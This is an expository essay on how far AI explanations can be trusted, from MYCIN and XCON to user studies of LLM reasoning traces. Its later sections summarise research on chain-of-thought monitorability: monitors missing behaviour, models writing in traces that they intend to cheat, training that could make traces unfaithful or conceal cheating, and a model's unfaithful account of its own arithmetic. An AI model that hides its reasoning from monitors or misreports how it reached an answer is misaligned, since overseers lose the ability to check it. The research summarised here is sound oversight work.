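Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates and gave each person eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. The last column below gives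 the share of responses in which participants rated the explanation as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (R) | Wrong answers accepted (W) | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
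| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures don't support this for the full trace. Its readers accepted more right answers but almost the same number of wrong ones, so their accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%, the same as for readers shown arguments on both sides. However, the samples are small, with about 100 judgements behind each percentage in the R and W columns, and a rough calculation suggests that the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

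The trace did not help readers reject wrong answers, which they accepted more than half the time. How much this matters depends on how often the system is right. If DeepSeek-R1 had been right nine times in ten and readers had accepted answers at the same rates, the trace would have raised their accuracy from about 59% to 72%, but someone who accepted every answer without reading the trace would have scored 90%. When a system is usually right, readers would do better to accept every answer unless the explanation helps them catch the wrong ones.

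The helpfulness ratings are more troubling. Readers rated the one-sided argument highest and the actual trace lowest. The argument was strictly post-hoc, since a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it after DeepSeek-R1 had produced the answer, yet it left readers most satisfied that they knew how the AI had reached its answer.

People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. They judged 55.8% of the answers correctly in the first case and 66.7% in the second. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have served as a warning. If so, a summary that tidies up the reasoning could remove a useful signal. Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries of roughly this kind instead of the full trace.

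They deliberately chose problems that the participants could not easily solve, because people who can check an answer have little need for an explanation. *ReTrace* (2025) tested ways of displaying traces visually, but its questions were easy. Readers judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly in every condition, whether they saw the raw trace or a diagram of it.

### Errors in the reasoning

A reader might still catch a bad answer by finding a flaw in the reasoning behind it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people. Each person saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted one error in the rest: a missing step, a contradiction, or an invented detail. Participants then said whether the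 reasoning contained an error and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they trusted the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers were quite good at finding contradictions and inventions. Missing steps were much harder to find, and some of the 39.4% who reported an error there were probably guessing, since 15.5% of readers reported errors in intact reasoning. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. MYCIN's rule about white blood cells had similar gaps, which a specialist could fill without noticing. Missing steps were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six models had produced without any planted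 errors.

People who noticed an error trusted the system much less (mean 1.99) than people who missed one (3.12), whose trust was about the same as that of people who read intact reasoning. Noticing the error may not have caused the distrust, since people who already disagreed with the verdict may have read more critically. Still, the comparison suggests that flawed reasoning reduces trust only slightly unless readers notice the flaw.

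Readers also reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded certain. With phrases such as "it is evident that", 40.5% reported an error, compared with 50.4% when the same reasoning contained words such as "might" and "perhaps". Trust and agreement hardly changed. MYCIN's phrase "strongly suggestive" corresponded to a certainty factor, but in this study the researchers assigned the tone at random, and readers could not know that it carried no information.

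Everyone in this experiment had to answer a direct question about errors, which probably made them more careful than ordinary readers. Even people whose task is to check can accept a wrong result because the work looks sensible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a small study of people reviewing what AI agents had done on a computer, six participants used the record of the process to find errors or gaps, and six said they had accepted a wrong outcome because the process seemed reasonable. Two participants did both.

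### When the reader knows more than the program

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had information that the AI lacked, like a physician who knows that a patient recorded as a drinker does not drink. The 752 participants decided whether to hire fictional job candidates and earned money for each correct decision. In the first 20 rounds, they saw the same education and experience ratings as the AI. In the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which they knew the AI did not have. This rating counted most in the formula that determined the correct answer.

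In each round, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, and the others also saw the AI's reasoning, which the researchers had edited into a short or a long version.

In the second half, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with the short version and 81.7% with the long version. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, but by only 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out what people knew.

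The effect is modest, and the measure, which is the gain in accuracy from the first half of the experiment to the second, may overstate it. In the first half, the AI was better at the task than people, so participants who followed it more closely after seeing its reasoning became slightly more accurate. That higher starting point would leave them less to gain later. Still, agreement with the AI also rose in the second half, when participants had been told exactly what the AI was missing and its reasoning gave them no new facts about the candidate.

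### Which sentence mattered

Readers of a trace may also misjudge how its parts depend on one another. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took traces that two models had written for school arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted sentence. They then showed 80 university graduates a sentence from a trace and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on. Participants also saw how the sentence would begin if the correct earlier sentence were missing.

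The participants answered 29% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the best participant reached 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than with Qwen3 (20.9%), so the result may vary a lot between models.

In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depends on its earlier remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that remark is deleted, the model instead begins writing about what it should find first. Deleting the earlier sentence that repeats the facts of the problem makes no difference, even though it includes the 60 metres, presumably because the problem itself is still in the model's input.

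This test is demanding and somewhat peculiar, because a sentence counts as important if deleting it changes what the model writes next, even if the final answer would stay the same. Participants who failed may have followed the arithmetic well, but they could not work out from the text which parts the model had depended on. A physician using MYCIN could type HOW to see which rules the system had used to reach a conclusion.

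## Why learned models have no readable steps to replay

MYCIN could answer HOW questions because people had written each of its rules in terms that physicians knew. But the work of writing rules by hand also limited expert systems. Models that learn from examples, especially neural networks, avoided most of this work and eventually did better than expert systems at many tasks, but they had no rules for a user to read.

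### The labour of writing rules

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers combine computer components so freely that most of the machines it sold were one of a kind, and someone had to check that the parts on each order would make a working computer. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a rule-based program to do this, called R1, which DEC later renamed XCON. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) recounts its first two years. The prototype of April 1979 took three person-months, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many as the basic task.

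DEC's experts could not simply list the special cases. They noticed what was missing when they saw the program get an order wrong. They swore they had told McDermott everything about two parts of the task, so he wrote those parts as ordinary LISP code, but they had left things out.

Six experts then checked the program's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC expected it to configure at least 90% of orders correctly before long, but from May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Wrong rules and missing rules each caused about a fifth of the reports, so together they affected roughly 16% of all orders. The other reports came from wrong component descriptions, input errors and misunderstandings by the staff. McDermott's explanation is that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

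Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that DEC needed more than 50 person-years to turn the XCON prototype into a product with about 3,500 rules. Each person added roughly one new rule per week, while also changing old ones. DEC could justify the expense because XCON configured over 97% of the orders for one family of computers, and Bobrow and colleagues had heard that it earned back its development cost every few months.

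Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, told physicians that nearly all the successes of rule-based systems had come outside medicine, in fields where the subject was limited and mistakes did less harm. They thought that even internal medicine was too broad to capture in rules. Diseases vary in how they appear, develop over time and affect one another, and a program without causal knowledge could not cope with combinations that its developers had not foreseen.

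Some tasks hardly suited rules. Bobrow and colleagues advised builders to avoid problems that required common sense, complicated spatial models or an understanding of English. They also wanted experts who could describe what they were doing, which is difficult when the skill is recognising a face or understanding a sentence. One of their success stories, the Dipmeter Advisor, interpreted measurements of the tilt of rock layers around an oil well. Its rules could run only after signal-processing code had found the relevant features in the data, and that code contained knowledge nobody had written as rules.

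### Too many rules to follow

XCON's rule base kept growing. The count fell only once, when McDermott's group rewrote the program.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| Published 1986 | about 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
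| Published 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The 1986 figure was probably already out of date when it appeared. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, which would be about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) explains that DEC's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so DEC divided the rules into modules to let each maintainer specialise.

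A reader could understand any one of these rules, but its effect also depended on the others. At each step, the interpreter tested all the rules. If several applied, it gave priority to one that matched more of the data, on the assumption that its author had meant it for a special case. A new rule could therefore stop an old one from applying in some situations, even though the old rule's text had not changed. Schwartz and colleagues describe the same problem in medical programs, where authors had to anticipate how each rule would interact with every other, and new knowledge often interfered with old knowledge in unexpected ways. MYCIN's 500 rules form about 125,000 pairs, and XCON's 6,200 form about 19 million. Maintainers had to know which of these pairs interacted, though most never did.

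McDermott saw early on that adding rules one at a time made the rule set convoluted and "less intelligible" to the people maintaining it. In 1980 his group rewrote it, removing about 300 rules and adding only 50, and the program could do more than before. He expected it to need more than one such rewrite.

XCON also took about 1,000 steps to configure a typical order, so a full trace would have listed about 1,000 rule applications. That trace would have been as faithful as MYCIN's, and each line would have been legible, but few people would have read it to the end. Rule systems were therefore becoming less legible before learned models replaced them.

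### A complete record without readable units

Anyone who has a trained neural network can replay its computation in full, multiplication by multiplication, but no person assigned a meaning to any of the intermediate steps.

Three small models with invented numbers show the difference. Each takes two symptoms, fever and a stiff neck, and estimates whether a patient has meningitis. A symptom counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise.

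The first model is a MYCIN-style rule: if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) of meningitis.

The second is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each symptom and converts the total into a probability:

score = −4 + 1.5 × fever + 3 × stiff neck

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The third is a neural network with one hidden layer, a row of intermediate values between the symptoms and the score. It has two such values, called hidden units, and replaces any negative result with 0:

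h₁ = max(0, 1 + 2 × fever − stiff neck)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − fever + 2 × stiff neck)

score = −8.5 + 2 × h₁ + 2.5 × h₂

The network converts its score into a probability as the logistic regression does. In practice, a training program would have found the numbers in both models by adjusting them until the predictions fitted data from past patients.

| Symptoms | Rule | Regression score | h₁ | h₂ | Network score | Probability, both learned models |
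|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | does not apply | −4 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 2% |
| Fever only | does not apply | −2.5 | 3 | 0 | −2.5 | 8% |
| Stiff neck only | does not apply | −1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% |

The two learned models give the same answer for every possible patient, but a physician can discuss only the regression. Its weight of 3 for a stiff neck means that a stiff neck multiplies the odds of meningitis by about 20. A physician may think this is too much, and can question it because the weight, though learned from data, is attached to something a person named.

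For a patient with both symptoms, the network's record is also short and exact: h₁ is 2, h₂ is 2, and the score is −8.5 + 4 + 5 = 0.5. This record is strictly faithful, and it is more complete than MYCIN's history tree, which left out the interpreter's workings. But h₁ is highest for a patient with only a fever and lowest for one with only a stiff neck, and no medical term describes such a quantity. A physician could disagree with MYCIN's conclusion that an organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, or order a test to check it, but no fact about the patient could show that h₁ should have been 3.

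The value 2 is also partly arbitrary. If we double every number in the formula for h₁ and halve h₁'s weight in the score, h₁ becomes 4 for this patient, and every prediction stays the same.

With two hidden units, a reader can work out by hand how a symptom affects the score. Fever raises h₁ by 2 and lowers h₂ by 1, so it adds 2 × 2 − 2.5 × 1 = 1.5 to the score, as in the regression. Nobody can do this by hand for a network with thousands of units in many layers, where the effect of one unit depends on the values of others. Researchers who study the internal states of language models try to find meanings for such units, or for combinations of them, after training.

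### Learning rules from data

A model learned from examples can still have readable steps. A program that learns a decision tree looks for the question that best separates the past cases, such as whether the patient has a stiff neck. It divides the cases by the answer and repeats the search within each group. Every path through the tree is an IF-THEN rule about named findings, so a program can print the path for a new patient, much as MYCIN printed its rules.

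Methods that learn rules or trees were not always less accurate than neural networks. In *An Empirical Comparison of Pattern Recognition, Neural Nets, and Machine Learning*, Weiss and Kapouleas (1989) tested several kinds of learning, including neural networks, on four real data sets, and the methods that learned rules or trees clearly performed best. These problems had relatively few features, whereas images and text have a great many. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a tree of questions about pixels would be hard to read even if it worked.

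A system can also learn more rules than a person could practically read. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (Doorenbos, 1993) describes an improvement that let two systems each learn more than 100,000 rules without slowing down significantly. A person reading one rule a minute for eight hours a day would need about seven months to get through one system's rules.

Each of MYCIN's rules came from an expert who believed it, even if the expert could not always justify it. A learned rule instead describes a pattern in past cases, and nobody has judged whether it makes sense until somebody reads it.

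### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. They tried logistic regression, neural networks, belief networks and rule-based systems, according to *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* (1995). Gregory Cooper, who had tested MYCIN's certainty factors with Clancey, worked on the project. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper and colleagues built eight models from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352.

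The project's rule learner produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. Physicians knew that asthma raises it. According to *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017), people with asthma tended to seek care sooner, and hospitals considered them very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. As a result, they died at a lower rate than the general population. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients' death rate low.

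The rule described the records accurately. Testing it on the other 4,352 patients could not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics among them had presumably received the same intensive treatment. A model that had learned that asthma was protective would even have scored slightly better on such a test. Finding the problem required someone with some medical knowledge to read the rule.

The neural network was more accurate than the logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77. These figures come from slides by Verma and Gill (2021) on a later paper about the case, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* by Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015). The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It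 had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

Caruana infers that the network had probably learned the asthma pattern, since it learned from the same patients, but nobody showed that it had. He worried more about other harmful patterns that the rule learner had missed, because the researchers would not have known to look for them. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment.

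About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a newer kind of model, the generalized additive model. It resembles logistic regression but replaces each weight with a curve that a physician can inspect on a graph. Their version also includes the combined effects of some pairs of findings. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk, chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk in this model, probably for similar reasons. The original rule learner had produced no rules about either, so physicians who read all its rules would have found the asthma problem but missed these two. Readable rules help people find errors in those rules, but they don't show what a different model has learned from the same data.

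The case is a less clear example of a trade-off between accuracy and readability. The Pittsburgh study mainly measured how many patients died among those whom a model predicted would survive, which matters most when deciding whom to send home. By this measure, the models' error rates were within 1% of one another over the range that Cooper and colleagues examined. The AUC, by contrast, covers the whole ranking of patients, including the sickest, whom no hospital would send home.

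Small differences in error rate can still matter when there are many patients. The United States had more than 900,000 hospital admissions for pneumonia in 1987. If hospitals had sent 30% of these patients home, a difference of one percentage point in the error rate would have meant about 2,700 more patients wrongly classified as safe. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper et al., 2005) therefore argued for seeking models with the highest possible predictive performance. The asthma rule complicates this argument, because a model can predict well under existing treatment and still give dangerous advice about changing it.

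### Getting readable knowledge from learned models

Some researchers wanted to make readability part of the definition of machine learning. In 1988 the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria. The weak criterion requires only that data improve a program's later performance. The strong criterion also requires the program to state what it has learned in explicit symbols. The "ultra-strong" criterion adds that people must be able to use that statement to perform the task better themselves. The asthma rule meets the strong criterion. Whether it meets the ultra-strong one depends on the task, because the rule would help a reader predict deaths in the old records but would mislead one deciding whom to admit.

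Other researchers kept the network and tried to extract rules from it. One method is to run the trained network on many cases and fit a decision tree to its answers. For the small network above, this gives the rule that meningitis is more likely than not if the patient has both symptoms. There are only four possible combinations of symptoms, so we can confirm that the rule always agrees with the network. With 30 yes-or-no findings there would be about a billion combinations, so researchers can test an extracted rule only on a sample, and it may be wrong about the rare patient for whom someone needs an explanation.

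LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016 in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of a case, observes how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. For a patient with both symptoms, this explanation would show that the stiff neck contributed about twice as much as the fever, but it would not include h₁ or h₂.

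This is a post-hoc explanation, but unlike Wick and Thompson's reconstructions, it comes from testing how the model responds. It can therefore be roughly faithful about which inputs mattered for a case without describing any of the steps between input and output. It is more faithful when a simple sum fits the model's behaviour near that case and when the altered copies resemble inputs the model would receive in practice.

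Ribeiro and colleagues also showed that such an explanation can expose an error like the one about asthma. They trained a model to tell wolves from huskies using photographs chosen so that only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 people with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the model after seeing examples of its predictions, but only 3 did after LIME highlighted the snow.

Cynthia Rudin objected to this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original, and that any other explanation is wrong for some cases, though users cannot tell which. She recommended building a readable model from the start, and considered it a myth that such a model must be less accurate. On carefully prepared tables of data with meaningful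 columns, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. One of her examples is a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that some American courts used.

The later pneumonia models support Rudin, since their developers reported that the models appeared to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems. Her argument is weaker for images and language, where individual inputs have little meaning and where neural networks had their greatest successes.

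Others doubt that readability matters so much, even where it is easy to achieve. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments such as aspirin before anyone knew how they worked, and that careful testing of a model's accuracy can matter more than an explanation. The asthma rule shows that such testing would have to include a trial of the decisions themselves, not just of predictions on old records. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see the model's weights were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much information. Physicians checking a list of rules for errors found the one about asthma, but a user deciding a single case may pay attention to the wrong things.

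### Early expectations in AI safety

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, early writers on the risks of AI, draw the same contrast in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The program never receives an applicant's race, but it approves fewer and fewer black applicants. If it is a complicated neural network, it may be almost impossible to find out why. If it uses decision trees or Bayesian networks (diagrams of named variables joined by probabilities), an auditor may discover that it relies on addresses in poor neighbourhoods. Like the physicians who read the asthma rule, the auditor would then have a named factor to question.

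In a 2013 essay, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out what he took to be a common view. Testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, and understanding its design lets people check it in further ways. Logic-based methods are usually more transparent than statistical ones, but many of the most useful methods are among the least transparent.

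Muehlhauser also doubted that the type of method alone determines how easy a system is to understand. He thought 200 logical rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he was less sure about 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. DEC's maintainers had already found 6,200 rules hard to manage, although they understood the terms used in each one. Neither his essay nor Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter covers the possibility of a neural network writing out its reasoning in English.

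## How a language model's reasoning trace is produced

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and it writes its reasoning like everything else, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network processes all the text so far, starting with the user's question, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. At first, people got models to write out reasoning by adding a phrase such as "let's think step by step" to the question. Developers now train some models, called reasoning models, to write out reasoning whatever the question.

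Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, express this loop as a formula:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

S₀ is the question, Sₖ is the text after k new tokens, M is the network and the random draw, and ⊕ means adding to the end. The paper compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. This person would write down intermediate results, perhaps in a private shorthand, and leave out most of the calculation between them.

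A reasoning trace is the model's working memory, which people can also read. It only has to contain what the next step requires, unlike MYCIN's history tree, which was a log and had to match what the interpreter had done.

### Two routes to the answer

For a question q, the model first draws a trace t from p(t | q), the distribution of traces given the question. It then draws an answer a from p(a | q, t). The question appears in both expressions, so it can affect the answer through the trace or directly.

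Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations, and it can also use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. When the model starts its answer, it can therefore draw directly on activations from the question, whatever the trace contains.

Suppose a model answers yes to a question 90% of the time after a trace that argues for yes, and 20% of the time after one that argues for no, so its answer depends heavily on the trace. A second model answers yes 90% of the time after either trace, so its answer comes from the question alone. Both models could write the same convincing argument for yes and then answer yes, and a reader could not tell from the text which model's answer depended on the trace.

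In the rule-based part of MYCIN, an entry such as alcoholism could affect the list of organisms only through a rule that mentioned it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direct route can include real reasoning. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model continued with "Austin". To find out how, they built a substitute for parts of the network out of 30 million features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which ones had influenced the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California,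 the model answered "Sacramento". It had inferred the state without writing it down, although the researchers also found a shortcut leading from Dallas to Austin.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that a model can take steps it doesn't write out, but not how often this happens.

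### Why long problems need a written trace

A model that can reason silently may still need a trace, because the network has a fixed number of layers and each can use only what lower layers have computed. This limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass, however many calculations the network does in parallel.

Some problems do not need many successive steps. A computer can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, all at the same time, then adding the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. Other problems seem to need many successive steps. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some fixed number, and repeating this a thousand times. Each squaring needs the previous result, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead.

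*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise using Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Without a trace, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that circuits of a small, fixed depth can solve. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. The theorem concerns what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, which training may not find. But the paper also reports experiments with transformers trained on four tasks, and the results fit the theory. On the three tasks thought to require successive steps, including repeated squaring, models without a trace needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out their steps succeeded with only a few layers.

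*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates the limit for real models. It counts the simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that can follow one another before the model produces something a person can read. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, this number is at most 11,662 at the maximum text length. Doubling the text length adds 20 operations. But each written token starts a new pass, so a trace of 1,000 tokens allows up to about 11.7 million operations in sequence.

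These are upper limits, and a model probably uses far fewer operations for anything we would call reasoning. A single pass can still fit several steps of an ordinary argument, so only fairly long problems require a model to write out its reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish the necessity of writing out reasoning from the propensity to do so. A model has to use the trace on a hard enough problem, but on an easier one it may write a trace because training has made this likely, even though it could reach the answer without one.

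*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that, in tests on existing models, written steps improved results only on benchmarks that require successive computation. It also cites an older experiment in which the success rate of Codex, an early programming model, fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain.

A problem that today's models can solve only with a trace may not require one from later models, because models are getting better at working without it. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how long a task models can complete without a trace, measuring length by the time a person would take. That length has been doubling about half as fast as an earlier study found for software tasks done with a trace. Redwood still attributes most of the improvement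 since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

The argument also depends on the network's design. Some researchers have proposed models that feed their activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such a model could reason for thousands of passes without producing anything readable, unless someone found a way to translate the activations.

### Needed but not necessarily readable

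A trace can be necessary for an answer without explaining it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the ones before it:

42 = 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1

If the program writes down only the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, it needs every earlier number to compute 42, but the page doesn't show the multiplications and additions. A program that computed two numbers in each pass and wrote down only the second would leave 1, 5, 42. Another program could add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it, leaving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would work equally well, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them.

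A language model could leave steps out of its reasoning trace or use words in unusual senses. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitors, programs that check traces for signs of particular behaviour, sometimes failed to detect that behaviour even when the model needed the trace to reach its answer.

### Where the readable English comes from

Most of the English in a trace comes from the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of human writing. To predict how a worked solution continues, it has to use "therefore" or "divide both sides" much as people do. Developers then train it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers. This training also favours text that people understand.

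Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning. The model writes many traces and answers, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the tokens that led to high scores more likely, including those in the trace. If the grader scores only the answer, a garbled trace that leads to a right answer gets the same score as a clear one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think reinforcement learning has so far shaped traces less than the earlier training on human text, but that this may change if developers expand reinforcement learning considerably.

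Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in leaving traces ungraded. A model that has learned to keep its answers inoffensive may still write in its trace that it is going to cheat on a test, because training has never penalised it for writing that there. They describe several ways in which training could make traces less readable or less faithful:

- With much more reinforcement learning, the model may drift away from ordinary English, as some earlier language models did when researchers rewarded them only for results.
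- Developers may reward the trace itself for being short, polite or well reasoned. The model can then learn to write what earns the reward, whatever produced the answer.
- The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training the answer to please people may also change the trace.
- Developers may use traces to find and repair training tasks on which the model cheats. The tasks left unrepaired would then be those on which the cheating did not show in the trace, and further training on them would reinforce it.

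One precaution is to keep graders from seeing the trace, but this can fail by accident. OpenAI disclosed that language-model graders had read traces along with answers in some of the training of its recent models. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a researcher at Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. OpenAI also reports, in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, that reinforcement learning at the scale it examined did not seem to make traces much less useful for predicting a model's behaviour. This finding is reassuring about the amount of training done so far, but OpenAI was evaluating its own methods, and the concern is mainly about much larger amounts of training.

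Many users see only the summaries that Palod and colleagues mention, and Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show the full trace. Users who can read the full trace may notice problems and report them, but a developer whose traces are public has an incentive to train them to look safe. Showing only a summary removes some of that incentive, but it also adds another text between the user and the computation. MYCIN's users could expand any line of an answer with HOW, but someone who sees only a summary can't check what it leaves out.

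### Explanations requested afterwards

A user can also ask a model how it arrived at an answer it has already given. The model then samples an explanation e from p(e | q, a), or from p(e | q, t, a) if the trace is still part of its input. This explanation cannot have helped to produce the answer, so it is post-hoc in the sense defined earlier, even though the same network generates both.

Lindsey and colleagues tested such an explanation on a simple sum. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

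The model's internal computation differed from its explanation. One group of features estimated the size of the result, combining a number near 36 with one near 60 to get a sum near 92. In parallel, another group looked up the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers traced the answer again in the conversation that included the explanation and found the same kinds of features.

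The researchers also showed that the features for the last digit affect what the model writes. The same features were active when the model completed a citation of volume 36 of a journal. To get the publication year, 1995, it had to add 36 to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the features for adding 6 and 9 with those for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998 instead.

The explanation was plausible, since carrying the 1 is a correct method and gives 95, but it was not faithful. Like one of Wick and Thompson's reconstructions, it reached the right result by steps that the original process had not taken. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but having learned to add through weight adjustments that improved its predictions.

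One sum in one small model cannot show how often this happens, but the parallel method may be common. *A geometric calculator*, by the AI company Goodfire, describes a model that adds numbers by computing several remainders at once. For 6 + 8, the model separately computes the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4, and combines these with others to get 14.

If Claude had written out the carrying before its answer, those words would have been part of the input when it produced "95", and the account might have been faithful as a list of written steps. The account still would not have explained how the model got from "6 + 9" to "15", which the model would have had to compute within a forward pass.

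### Reading the internal steps

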